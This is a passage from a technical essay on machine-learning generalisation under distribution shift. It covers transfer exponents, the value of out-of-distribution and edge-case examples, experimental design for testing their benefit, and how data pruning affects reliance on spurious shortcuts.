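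Weighting also has this problem. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the label 1 up to 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. Deployment inputs all lie above 0.9. The threshold with the lowest training error is 0.7, which labels every deployment input 0. Weighting the examples above 0.9 moves the threshold to 1, which labels every deployment input 1. This reduces the error from 100% to zero if the correct deployment label is 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if the correct label is 0. In the second case the labels have changed since training, but placing the deployment inputs between the training inputs, as with the odd and even marks, makes the example consistent with covariate shift.

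These theorems apply only when the learner has no labels from deployment. If a developer knew that one of the two imagined labellings was correct, a single labelled deployment input would show which. This is the simplest theoretical argument for including edge cases in training data, although real problems have far more than two possible labellings.

### What deployment labels are worth

Most problems fall somewhere between a well-specified regression and the odd and even marks. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, measure where with a number they call the transfer exponent, ρ. It is the smallest number for which every rule in the learner's class satisfies

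(excess error in deployment)^ρ ≤ C × (excess error in training)

for some constant C. Excess error is how much worse a rule does than the best rule in the class. Take C = 1. If ρ = 1, a rule within 1% of the best in training is within 1% in deployment. If ρ = 2, it can be 10% worse in deployment. If some rule is perfect in training but wrong in deployment, as a complete shortcut is, ρ is infinite.

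Their theorem assumes that the class of rules has limited complexity and that label noise meets a standard condition. It holds even if the best rule in training is not a best rule in deployment, but ρ is then infinite. With clean labels, the lowest deployment error a learner can guarantee from n training labels and m deployment labels is then roughly the smaller of

(d/n)^(1/ρ) and d/m

where d measures the complexity of the class. Setting d aside, n training labels are worth about n^(1/ρ) deployment labels. Ten thousand training labels are worth 10,000 deployment labels if ρ = 1, 100 if ρ = 2 and 10 if ρ = 4. Up to a constant factor, a learner loses nothing by ignoring the less informative of the two samples, if it knows which one that is. Hanneke and Kpotufe give an algorithm that does about as well without knowing. It keeps the rules that do nearly as well as possible on the deployment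 labels, then picks the one that best fits the training labels.

By this account, extra labels from deployment can be a waste of money. If ρ = 2 and the developer already has 10,000 ordinary examples, 20 deployment labels will hardly change what is achievable. If ρ is infinite, the ordinary examples guarantee nothing, so any guarantee must come from the deployment labels. The density ratio can't distinguish these cases. For instance, the rules might be straight boundaries through the shared centre of two spheres, with training inputs on the smaller sphere and deployment inputs on the larger. No input occurs in both, so the density ratio is useless, but ρ = 1 because each boundary cuts both spheres in the same proportions.

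Training data can be more useful than data from deployment. If the task is to locate a threshold on a line and deployment inputs are spread evenly around it, a hundred labels from deployment locate it to within about 1/100. If the training inputs are instead concentrated around the threshold so that ρ is 1/2, a hundred labels locate it to within about 1/10,000, ignoring constants. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) describes the same effect, in which source data with more mass at the decision boundary are more useful than target data. The theory therefore supports including edge cases near the boundary of a category, even if they are rare in deployment.

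The result depends on accurate labels close to the boundary, where people often disagree. In the general theorem, training data with noisier labels are worth fewer deployment labels. A thousand edge cases may therefore be worth more than a thousand random inputs if they are labelled carefully, but perhaps not if the labelling is hurried.

Hanneke and Kpotufe also consider a developer who can buy labels from either distribution at different prices. Their procedure buys batches from both, doubling the budget each time, and stops when either sample is good enough. It comes close to the lowest possible cost without requiring an estimate of ρ, but it needs a large supply of unlabelled deployment inputs. They describe their procedures as theoretical.

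### When a few outside examples help and many do harm

In the two-feature regression, edge cases improved the model at (1, −1) without affecting it at (1, 1). This was possible because a and b are separate quantities. When predictions for both kinds of input depend on the same parameter, extra examples of one kind can make the model worse on the other.

De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, study this with two classes of numbers, each with a bell-shaped distribution. The model places its threshold halfway between the two class averages. It trains on 100 examples from the target distribution, on which it is tested, and m examples from another distribution in which both classes are 1.6 units higher, treating all the examples alike. Its error on the target is lowest at m = 28. With many more outside examples, the error rises above its level with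 none.

With only 100 examples, the threshold varies a lot from sample to sample. Adding m extra examples reduces this variation even if they are slightly off, but it also moves the threshold to the right, on average by 1.6 × m/(100 + m). At m = 28 the average movement is 0.35, which is worth accepting for a steadier threshold. As m grows, the movement approaches 1.6 and less variation remains to be removed.

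De Silva and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. When a network had to tell birds from cats, adding slightly rotated pictures steadily reduced its error on upright ones. With rotations of 60° and 135°, a few rotated pictures helped, but using 20 times as many rotated pictures as upright ones led to a higher error than using fewer. Rotation doesn't change whether a picture shows a bird or a cat, so this harm can occur without wrong labels. Adding sketches had a similar effect on a photograph classifier trained with only ten photographs per class. Adding ImageNet photographs, however, kept improving a network's accuracy on the similar pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, although more CIFAR-10 pictures would have improved it faster.

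With more target examples, the initial drop in error became smaller or disappeared, and in some cases outside examples raised the error from the start. A developer with millions of ordinary examples should therefore not expect edge cases to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs. The reason to add them is to improve accuracy on other inputs, which has to be weighed against any loss of accuracy on ordinary ones.

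Weighting can limit that cost. De Silva and colleagues minimised

α × (average loss on target examples) + (1 − α) × (average loss on outside examples)

*A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David et al., 2010) introduced the idea and derived a bound for choosing the best combination of target and outside examples. In the experiments, the best weight on the target examples, α, was often very close to 1 but never exactly 1, so the outside examples always had some value. The bound did not predict that error would fall and then rise.

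To use this remedy, a developer must know which examples come from outside the target distribution and have held-out target data for tuning α. De Silva and colleagues consider both conditions hard to meet because they are concerned with accidental contamination. When neither condition was met, data augmentation and pre-training did not stop the error from rising. A developer who adds edge cases on purpose knows which ones they are and usually has plenty of held-out ordinary data, so accuracy is easier to protect on ordinary inputs than on deployment inputs. Tuning α for deployment inputs would require labelled examples of those too.

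### What coverage means in work on language models

Two groups published papers called *The Coverage Principle* in 2025, and they mean different things by coverage. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), whose paper was later retitled *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define it as a set of inputs. Suppose a model has learned from examples that "the country of Lyon" and "the country of Nice" lead to the same answer whenever the same question follows, such as which currency the country uses. If the training data also include the answer to a new question about the country of Lyon, the model can swap in Nice and give the same answer. The coverage of a training set consists of its own inputs plus every input that such swaps can reach. If a model generalises only by swapping, the training data do not constrain its answers to inputs outside this set.

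Chang and colleagues made two random lookup tables, each of which takes a pair of symbols from a set of 50 and returns one symbol. To answer a three-symbol input, a model has to look up the first two symbols in one table, then look up the result and the third symbol in the other. They trained small language models from scratch on inputs that used only 70% of the entries in each table. On inputs that required a missing entry, accuracy stayed at chance, 1 in 50, throughout training. This is expected, because the entries were random and nothing else in the data revealed them.

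The results for inputs within the coverage are more useful for judging redundancy. A single shared context is formally enough to establish that two fragments are equivalent, but the models learned quickly only when there were several. Inputs with little such evidence were slow to improve even with long training. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is why models struggle with rare combinations that are technically in-distribution. Another example of two familiar fragments behaving alike may supply the evidence a model needs to handle a rare combination, even if the example looks redundant. The data required grew at least with the square of the number of symbols, and making the model 20 times larger did not reduce it.

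The random tables are designed to exclude other routes to a correct answer. Real language has regularities that a model can exploit without swapping, such as the fact that a + b equals b + a, so a chatbot will not necessarily fail outside this kind of coverage. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which a model has to combine familiar operations into new tasks. It replaces the yes-or-no question of support with a continuous measure, "module coverage", which ranges from uniform sampling of the operations to the extreme cases that earlier experiments tested, in which support fails outright.

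For Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, coverage belongs to the trained model. It concerns how much probability the model gives to good responses. They define a coverage profile as

Cov_N = probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

where x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the data, π is the probability of that response in the data and π̂ is its probability under the model. It is the share of responses that the model makes at least N times too rare, so a lower value is better. If a response has a probability of 1% in the data and 0.001% under the model, the ratio is 1,000. That is a failure at N = 100 but not at N = 10,000.

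N corresponds to the number of attempts in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes N responses and a checker picks the best. Chen and colleagues prove that this method works if and only if coverage is good at about that N. Reinforcement learning probably needs something similar, because it strengthens responses that earn a reward and can't strengthen one the model never produces. Chen and colleagues' main theorem is that maximum likelihood training improves coverage faster than the usual measure of loss would suggest, provided that the model class contains the true data distribution. In an experiment with paths through graphs, a model's coverage got worse at some points in training while its average fit to the data kept improving, so average loss was again an incomplete guide to later performance.

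A model can have good coverage in this sense and still fail completely on rare cases. Chen and colleagues give the example of a response that occurs with a small probability, say one in 10,000. A training set of 1,000 examples will probably not contain it, and the fitted model will then give it a probability of zero. This makes the usual loss infinite, but Cov_N is at most 0.0001 because the profile weights each response by how often it occurs in the data. The theory also assumes that prompts have the same distribution before and after the later stages of training. It explains how a model inherits what its data contain, but does not guarantee good behaviour on prompts or responses missing from the data.

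### The distribution of text

One objection is that nobody knows the distribution of text, so a developer cannot look up the density ratio of two essays. A reader of Herd's post made a similar complaint about the "relevant dimensions" of a language model's inputs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure cannot be estimated in general, because it depends on the unknown probabilities π. They instead use a tournament, which compares several versions of a model on the same data and selects the one that no other version beats badly on many responses.

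A developer can sample conversations from a distribution and count their features without having a formula for the distribution. Suppose that users ask a model to take an irreversible action in 2 of every 100,000 training conversations and in 1 of every 100 conversations after deployment. Such requests are then 500 times as common in deployment as in training. The density ratio of deployment to training must be at least 500 for some individual conversation, because the ratio for a group is an average over its members. Counting can therefore prove that coverage is poor but not that it is good, since two sets of conversations can match on every feature the developer counted and differ on another.

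The objection still applies in full to deployments that have not happened yet. If a future system will face decisions that no present system faces, there are no conversations from which to estimate how often those decisions will arise. Directional coverage requires less information. In the two-feature regression, the prediction at (1, −1) depends on the number of edge cases and the penalty, not on how often such points will occur in deployment. A developer could have written useful edge cases without forecasting their frequency, but only after noticing that x₁ and x₂ always agreed in the training data. That is easy to notice with two features, but in a large collection of text, innumerable features, most of them unnamed, always occur together.

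## How to test whether extra examples help under shift

A developer who notices that two features always occur together can write edge cases in which only one of them appears. If the developer then trains the model with and without these cases and compares the two scores on the usual held-out data, the comparison has almost no chance of detecting a benefit.

### Why the ordinary test set is not enough

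Suppose the held-out test has 10,000 items and the model gets 95% right. The standard error of that score, which is how much it would typically vary with the choice of test items, is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.22 percentage points. If edge cases make up 0.05% of the data, the test contains about five of them. Getting all five right instead of all five wrong would raise the score by 0.05 percentage points, less than a quarter of the standard error.

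Giving both models the same test items doesn't solve the problem. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same data with different random seeds. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of held-out items. At that rate, two models would disagree on about 690 of 10,000 items even if the edge cases had no effect. Chance could easily produce a difference of about 26 items (√690) in their scores, while the edge cases can contribute only five.

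A larger test would work in principle. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent test items. To detect a rise from 95% to 95.05%, n is about 3 million. On a test made up entirely of edge cases, a rise from 50% to 60% needs fewer than 400. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends this kind of separate scoring for rare groups and notes that standard leaderboards seldom provide it. The ordinary test is still necessary, because it shows whether the edge cases are redundant in the first place.

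### Adding, replacing and varying the number

A fair test compares adding k edge cases with adding k ordinary examples. Otherwise, a higher score on edge cases could come from the extra training data alone.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared edited examples with the same number of ordinary ones. They used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier researchers had taken 1,700 sentence pairs and paid people to make small edits that changed the correct label, which brought the total to 8,300. Models trained on all 8,300 did better on unfamiliar kinds of text than models trained on the original 1,700, but no better than models trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs.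 Without the last comparison, the edits would have seemed to cause the improvement.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the gain came from more varied wording. The original pairs contained about 21,500 different four-word sequences, the edited set 42,500 and the ordinary set of the same size 60,200. On test sentences with the phrase "and false is not true" added, models trained on the edited set did worse than those trained on either of the other two.

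Comparing equal numbers of edge cases and ordinary examples is fair only if both cost the same to produce. If an edge case takes five times as long to write and label, a developer deciding how to spend a budget should compare k edge cases with 5k ordinary examples.

Replacing k of n ordinary examples with edge cases keeps the training set the same size. For any single value of k, this is the same experiment as starting with n − k ordinary examples and adding k edge cases for one model and k more ordinary examples for the other. The two designs differ only when k varies, because replacement removes more ordinary data as k grows.

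Researchers should vary k, because a single value may be too small to correct a shortcut, as with the marked cows on sand, or large enough to do harm, as in De Silva and colleagues' experiments. It also helps to nest the samples, so that the set of 100 edge cases contains the set of 30. The difference between the two results then doesn't come partly from drawing an entirely new set of examples.

### Ambiguous data with a few counterexamples

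The clearest designs begin with training data that fit the intended rule and a shortcut equally well, although the two rules give different answers elsewhere. The experimenter then adds a few counterexamples, which are training examples on which the rules disagree, and tests which rule the model has learned.

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) did this with RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. In one task, the model had to sort sentences by whether the main verb ended in "-ing". In the training data, every sentence with such a verb also contained the word "the", and no other sentence did. The test sentences reversed this pattern. A score of 1 meant that the model always followed the verb, −1 that it always followed "the", and 0 that it favoured neither. The researchers built 20 such tasks by pairing four grammatical features with five superficial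 ones. They then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with counterexamples (10, 30 or 100 in 10,000).

They took two precautions that other experiments should copy. They first checked, on unambiguous data, that each model could learn each feature by itself, and excluded those that couldn't. Otherwise a model that couldn't recognise irregular verbs would have looked like one that preferred the shortcut. They also generated the test sentences from different templates than the training sentences, so a model could not succeed by recognising a template.

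The results depended heavily on how much text the model had read before the task.

| Words of earlier training | Share of counterexamples at which the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Never completed the switch, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Partly followed the grammatical rule with none |

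Counterexamples did little for the model trained on a billion words at a share of 0.1% but helped much more at 0.3%, so testing only the smaller share would have been misleading. When the intended feature was an irregular past-tense verb and the shortcut was title-style capitalisation, ten counterexamples were enough for the model with the most earlier training. Those ten were close to redundant in-distribution, since leaving out ten sentences in 10,000 could lower accuracy there by at most about 0.1 percentage points. When the shortcut was sentence length, most models needed no counterexamples to ignore it.

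These were generated sentences with exact rules, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how many examples a real dataset needs. Warstadt and colleagues also cite experiments by Jha and colleagues on number sequences, in which moving models toward deep rules was harder than moving them away from shallow ones.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A developer with a finished model can run a test that takes less compute. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019), Liu, Schwartz and Smith start with a model that does well on its ordinary test set but badly on a "challenge" set of difficult inputs. They train it further on a small number of challenge examples, then test it again on both sets.

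| Result of the further training | Likely explanation | Case from the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The challenge score rises to near the ordinary score, which stays high | The original training data lacked such examples | Irrelevant phrases added to a sentence |
| Neither score changes much | The model can't readily learn to handle these inputs | Misspelt words |
| The ordinary score falls | The challenge examples conflict with the original data, or have a shortcut of their own | Reasoning about numbers |

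For the irrelevant phrases, 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap for one of the two models tested. Although that is less than 0.03% of the size of the original training set, those examples made up all of the data in the final stage of training, so they had far more influence than 100 examples mixed in from the start would have had. The result shows that the model could learn from a few unusual examples, but not that it would have done so if they had been only 0.03% of its training data.

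If extra examples don't help when added late in training, they might still have worked earlier. Yang and Park's models of city positions, for example, could not merge their two maps once these had formed. Someone who wants to know whether to put edge cases in the original training data also has to train at least one model with them included from the start.

A fall in the ordinary score deserves attention, as the number problems show. Further training closed the gap completely, with 100 examples for one model and 750 for the other, but both models got worse at the original task. Liu and colleagues found that 35% of the challenge examples had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and that 95% of those had the same label. Three simple rules scored over 80% without any arithmetic.

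Inoculation can also fail outright. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, studied a model that judged statements about tables and often ignored the relevant rows. Fine-tuning it on altered examples did not fix this and made it perform worse overall.

### Comparing models at equal in-distribution accuracy

Extra examples can change ordinary accuracy too, particularly when k is large. Shifted accuracy usually rises with in-distribution accuracy, as Miller and colleagues found, so a gain under shift may just reflect a model that is better all round. To check, a researcher can train many models on ordinary data only and fit a line to their two accuracies:

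logit(shifted accuracy) = w × logit(in-distribution accuracy) + b

where logit(a) = ln[a/(1 − a)], and w and b are the slope and intercept. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, which makes the relationship straighter. The amount by which a model's shifted accuracy exceeds the line's prediction is called its effective robustness.

Suppose w = 1 and b = −1. The line then predicts 87.5% accuracy under shift for a model with 95% in-distribution accuracy, and 88.6% for one with 95.5%. If adding edge cases raises in-distribution accuracy from 95% to 95.5% and shifted accuracy to 88.6%, more ordinary data could have produced the same improvement. If shifted accuracy rises to 92% instead, more ordinary data probably could not have produced that improvement.

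The line is useful because ordinary data tend to move a model along it, while helpful edge cases should lift the model above it. Miller and colleagues trained networks on between 1% and 80% of CIFAR-10 and tested them on a newer version of the dataset. These networks fell on the same line as networks trained on the full training set, and so did networks tested after each pass through the data.

The method depends on a linear relationship between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on shifted inputs, which does not always hold. On tissue images from a hospital missing from the training data, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The spread remained large even after Miller and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model.

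The slope can also be negative. Sanyal and colleagues found this with satellite images when models memorised wrong labels. They also found it with handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the label, but only when enough of the labels were wrong. If the slope is negative, a model that gets worse on ordinary data should improve under shift, so a researcher who assumes the usual positive slope would correct in the wrong direction.

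Another problem is that added examples change the training distribution. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet with models trained on captioned photographs from another collection. The caption-trained models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the test was drawn from the captioned photographs. Each group looked more robust when the test didn't match its training data, because the mismatch lowered its in-distribution score. Robustness was measured as accuracy on shifted inputs beyond what that score predicted, so a lower score made the predicted accuracy easier to exceed.

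Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both in-distribution tests at once. In one comparison, this cut the average advantage of ImageNet models on a CIFAR-10 variant from 3.9 points to 0.6. Fifty edge cases among 10,000 examples barely change the training distribution, so one ordinary in-distribution test is probably enough. If edge cases are a fifth of the data, the researcher should also hold some of them out as a second in-distribution test.

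### Other explanations for a gain or a failure

If the model trains for a fixed number of passes through the data, a larger training set also means more updates, so all versions of the model should get the same number of updates. That number must be large enough for the model to learn from rare examples, which took the toy classifier far longer than learning from ordinary ones.

The added examples may change the balance of labels. If every added edge case is a two-tined fork labelled "fork", the model may just learn to answer "fork" more often, and it would then score well on a test made up of two-tined forks. Liu and colleagues warn that their method is uninformative when nearly all the challenge examples share a label. The edge cases should have the same mix of labels as the ordinary examples they are compared with, and the test should include objects such as rakes, for which "fork" is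 wrong.

Experimenters also have to allow for variation between random seeds. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out data. One of their shifted tests used sentence pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second, and accuracy on it ranged from 0% to 66%. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) found that the seed used in a model's original training also matters. On a related set of difficult examples, pairs of models agreed 88% of the time if they shared that seed and 82% if they did not.

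A range of 66 points across 100 runs corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 13 points if the scores follow a bell curve. With five runs per version, an experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 23 points. Detecting a 10-point difference with the same probability would take about 27 runs per version. More test items would not reduce this number, because the variation is between models. The choice of edge cases also adds random variation, so each run should use a fresh sample of them.

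Researchers can also create a false gain by choosing the best model by its score on the shifted test. If 20 training settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 13 points, the best score will on average be 24 points above the mean. An experimenter who tuned the model trained with edge cases this way, but ran the comparison model only once, would find a large benefit even if the edge cases had no effect.

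This has happened in research on domain generalization, which tries to make models work in settings absent from their training data. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed, a standardised comparison of 14 methods, showed that most earlier gains came from inconsistent evaluation. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that most gains on a popular dataset of coloured digits vanished when researchers stopped using the shifted test data to choose the model.

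The simplest control is to choose models on held-out ordinary data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which introduced DomainBed, also describes leaving out each training setting in turn and choosing the model configuration that does best on the settings left out. It allows each method only 20 tries when models are chosen on the shifted distribution. The clinical study chooses models in a separate environment where the misleading correlation has intermediate strength. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends several shifted tests because it is harder to tune a model to all of them by accident.

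### Tests at several distances from the added examples

A test that closely resembles the added examples shows whether the model learned from them, but little about how well it will handle less similar inputs. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) returned to the number problems with a BERT model and much larger sets of examples. After about 10,000 examples, the model seemed to have learned the task. They then trained it on problems with numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299. Accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. The model had probably memorised how particular pairs of numbers compare.

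The same model did better with sentences such as "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". What it learned with one verb carried over to other verbs, but training on simple sentences did not prepare it well for complex ones. Tests therefore have to measure distance separately for each way the inputs can vary. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) applies the same idea to edited sentences, with separate tests for kinds of edit missing from training.

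Gains can shrink and then turn into losses as test inputs become less like the added examples. In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) trained a question-answering model further on 700 questions from a challenge set that has a misleading sentence at the end of each passage. They also tested it with each passage's sentences shuffled, on the original questions, and on trivia questions from other sources. The scores measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

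| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sentence at the end | 71.0 | 81.3 | +10.3 |
| Same passages, sentences shuffled | 69.1 | 73.9 | +4.9 |
| Original questions | 86.3 | 84.2 | −2.1 |
| Trivia from other sources | 49.8 | 48.0 | −1.8 |

About half of the gain disappeared when the misleading sentence moved, which suggests that the model had partly learned to ignore the last sentence. The remaining gain may also be overstated because the model may have remembered some answers. The added questions came from the same challenge set as the test, and Chen and Tanrikulu describe no held-out portion of it.

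A distant test can mislead in the other direction. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. A model fine-tuned only on Python programming chose the better answer to American history questions 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models generally preferred more predictable text, which often led to the right choice, so the high score did not show that the model was judging how well responses followed instructions. The models frequently failed on questions that offered a reward, such as $100, for answering incorrectly. However far a shifted test is from the training data, it must contain inputs on which the intended rule and a plausible shortcut give different answers.

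Clymer and colleagues also fine-tuned models on up to 650 examples of the target task to estimate the best score the models could reach. If a model scores 60% after training on other tasks and 75% after training on the target task, it has reached 80% of its apparent best score. A score of 60% would be much less worrying if the best attainable score were 62%.

Some tests should also resemble the original training data in everything except the feature of interest. A model may behave well on inputs that look like the added examples, or like a test, but return to its old behaviour in contexts that resemble the rest of its training data.

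### A complete experiment

The cows and camels example can be turned into a full experiment with real photographs. Each training set begins with the same 10,000 ordinary pictures, half showing cows on grass and half showing camels on sand. There are five versions, with k set to 10, 30, 100 and 300.

| Version | Added pictures | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Shows whether the network relies on the background |
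| Ordinary | k more ordinary pictures | Controls for the amount of data |
| Edge cases | k/2 different cows on sand and k/2 different camels on grass | The treatment |
| Copies | One cow on sand and one camel on grass, each copied k/2 times | Separates extra weight from variety |
| Ceiling | Several thousand pictures like those in the shifted tests | Shows what the network can learn |

All versions get the same number of updates and the same balance of cows and camels. The researcher chooses the training settings once, using held-out ordinary pictures, then trains 30 networks for each version and value of k. Each network gets a new seed and a new sample of added pictures. The baseline and the ceiling don't depend on k, so the total is 420 networks. This is practical for a small classifier. For comparison, Warstadt and colleagues did 3,471 fine-tuning runs.

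Five tests, none of which shares a photograph with the training data, cover different distances:

| Test | Contents |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10,000 cows on grass and camels on sand |
| Near | 1,000 cows on sand and camels on grass |
| Middle | 1,000 cows in rocky deserts and camels in forests |
| Far | 1,000 drawings of cows on sand and camels on grass |
| Training-like | 1,000 pictures from the same farms and cameras as the ordinary training set, with only the ground exchanged |

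Before training starts, the researcher names one main comparison, between edge cases and ordinary pictures at k = 100 on the middle test. Otherwise, with four values of k and several tests, some comparison is likely to look impressive by chance. The hypothesis is that 100 edge cases raise accuracy on that test by at least 10 points without lowering ordinary accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

If networks vary as much as the copies of BERT did, with a standard deviation of 13 points, the difference between two averages of 30 runs has a standard error of 3.4 points. The experiment then has slightly more than an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain. Ordinary accuracy should vary much less. With the 0.11-point standard deviation that D'Amour and colleagues found on ImageNet, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.03 points.

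A difference near zero on the middle test would count against the claim, because the 95% confidence interval would exclude differences larger than about 7 points. This holds only if the baseline does badly on the test and the ceiling version does well. If the baseline already does well, the network had no shortcut to correct. If the ceiling version does badly, the network may be unable to learn the task from any number of edge cases.

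A gain on the near test alone would mean that the network had learned about cows on sand and camels on grass but still relied on backgrounds in general. If the network improves on every test except the training-like one, it has probably learned to ignore the background in certain kinds of photograph. If the copies help as much as the different edge cases, the developer could collect two pictures instead of 100 and give them more weight.

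## What happens when examples that look redundant are removed

Data pruning reverses the cows and camels experiment, in which researchers add examples and check for an improvement. A developer removes examples from a finished training set, trains a new model and checks whether it performs worse. Testing the new model on shifted inputs shows whether the examples that looked redundant were useful, but many pruning studies omit this test because they aim to save computing time. To control for the amount of data, researchers should compare a pruned set, also called a coreset, with a random subset of the same size.

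### How pruning methods score examples

Most methods train a preliminary model on all the data, use it to score each example, and discard either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring examples. Freese and Theunissen tested two common scores. One of them, the forgetting score, counts how often the model gets an example right on one pass through the data and wrong on the next. An example whose results over six passes are wrong, right, wrong, right, right, wrong scores 2, and an example that the model never gets right has an infinite score.

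The other score, EL2N, measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the training label early in training:

EL2N = √[(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + …]

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives to the first label, and y₁ is 1 if that is the training label and 0 otherwise. With two labels, the score is √2 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the training label. In practice, researchers average the score over several networks.

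Suppose a network has begun to tell cows from camels by the background, and five of its training pictures have these scores:

| Picture | Training label | Probability of that label | EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Cow | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Near-copy of the same picture | Cow | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Blurred cow on grass | Cow | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Cow on sand | Cow | 0.10 | 1.27 |
| Camel on sand | Cow (an error) | 0.03 | 1.37 |

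The score depends only on how badly the network does on a picture, so a developer who keeps the two hardest pictures gets the labelling error along with the counterexample. Keeping the two easiest would leave a picture and its copy.

A third score is the size of the gradient, which is how strongly an example would push the model's parameters. According to *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025), EL2N was meant to approximate this score. In the toy classifier with two numbers per picture, the gradient's length is √26 × (1 − p) for every picture, so it ranks the pictures the same way EL2N does.

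Other methods judge redundancy by closeness instead of error. They use a pretrained network to turn each example into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure the embedding's distance from the centre of its cluster. Methods for removing near-duplicates keep one example from each pair with very similar embeddings.

Du, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning*, found that methods designed to pick difficult examples can pick very different ones. Some even tended to pick examples that the model already classified correctly and that lay far from the boundary between classes.

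### When pruning strengthens a shortcut

Average accuracy can hide the damage that pruning does. Researchers therefore divide the test set into groups, usually one for each combination of label and shortcut feature, and report the lowest accuracy in any group, called the worst-group accuracy. In Waterbirds, a standard set of bird pictures, 95% of the training waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A model that judged only by the background would get about 95% right on data with the same proportions and none right in its worst group.

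*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of pruning by this measure. It covers ten datasets of images and text, five scores, and several rules for choosing examples by score. All models trained for about the same number of steps, and the subsets had balanced classes where the data allowed it. The table gives worst-group accuracy on six of the datasets for models trained on 40% of the data, with EL2N as the measure of difficulty.

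| Dataset | Random 40% | Hardest 40% | Easiest 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 62.0 | 87.2 | 0.0 |
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 74.6 | 30.2 |
| Cars on city or country backgrounds | 44.8 | 52.0 | 15.6 |
| Online comments | 77.4 | 63.0 | 43.2 |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 60.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Hair colour in CelebA portraits | 58.9 | 38.3 | 79.0 |

Across all ten datasets, training on the hardest examples worked better than training on a random subset on six, equally well on one and worse on three. Training on the easiest examples worked worse than the random subset on nine. When a shortcut is strong, the easy examples are mostly those for which it predicts the right label, so keeping only those removes the counterexamples. Dharmasiri and colleagues measure the association between a shortcut feature and a label by dividing how often the feature occurs with that label by how often it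 occurs overall, so a value of 1 means no association. In pictures of cars next to other objects, the value was 1.92 in a random tenth of the data, 2.0 in the easiest tenth and 1.54 in the hardest. With one of the embedding scores, it stayed at 1.92 or 1.93 under every selection rule, which makes that kind of score less likely to strengthen a shortcut unintentionally.

Weakening the association was not enough when the subset was small. On Waterbirds and the cars with objects, the researchers built subsets with the same number of examples from each group, choosing the hardest, the easiest or random examples within each group. Worst-group accuracy was similar or lower with the hardest examples than with the others, even though the association was equally weak in all three subsets. Dropping the hardest 3% before choosing the rest helped in several cases where the hardest examples had done very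 badly. Wrongly labelled examples and very unusual pictures tend to have the highest difficulty scores, which may also partly explain why keeping hard examples did so badly on the portraits.

Models trained on some of the subsets in this study also scored at least 10 points lower in average accuracy than models trained on a random subset. In those cases, the pruning had removed some examples that were not redundant.

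### Pruning that weakens a shortcut

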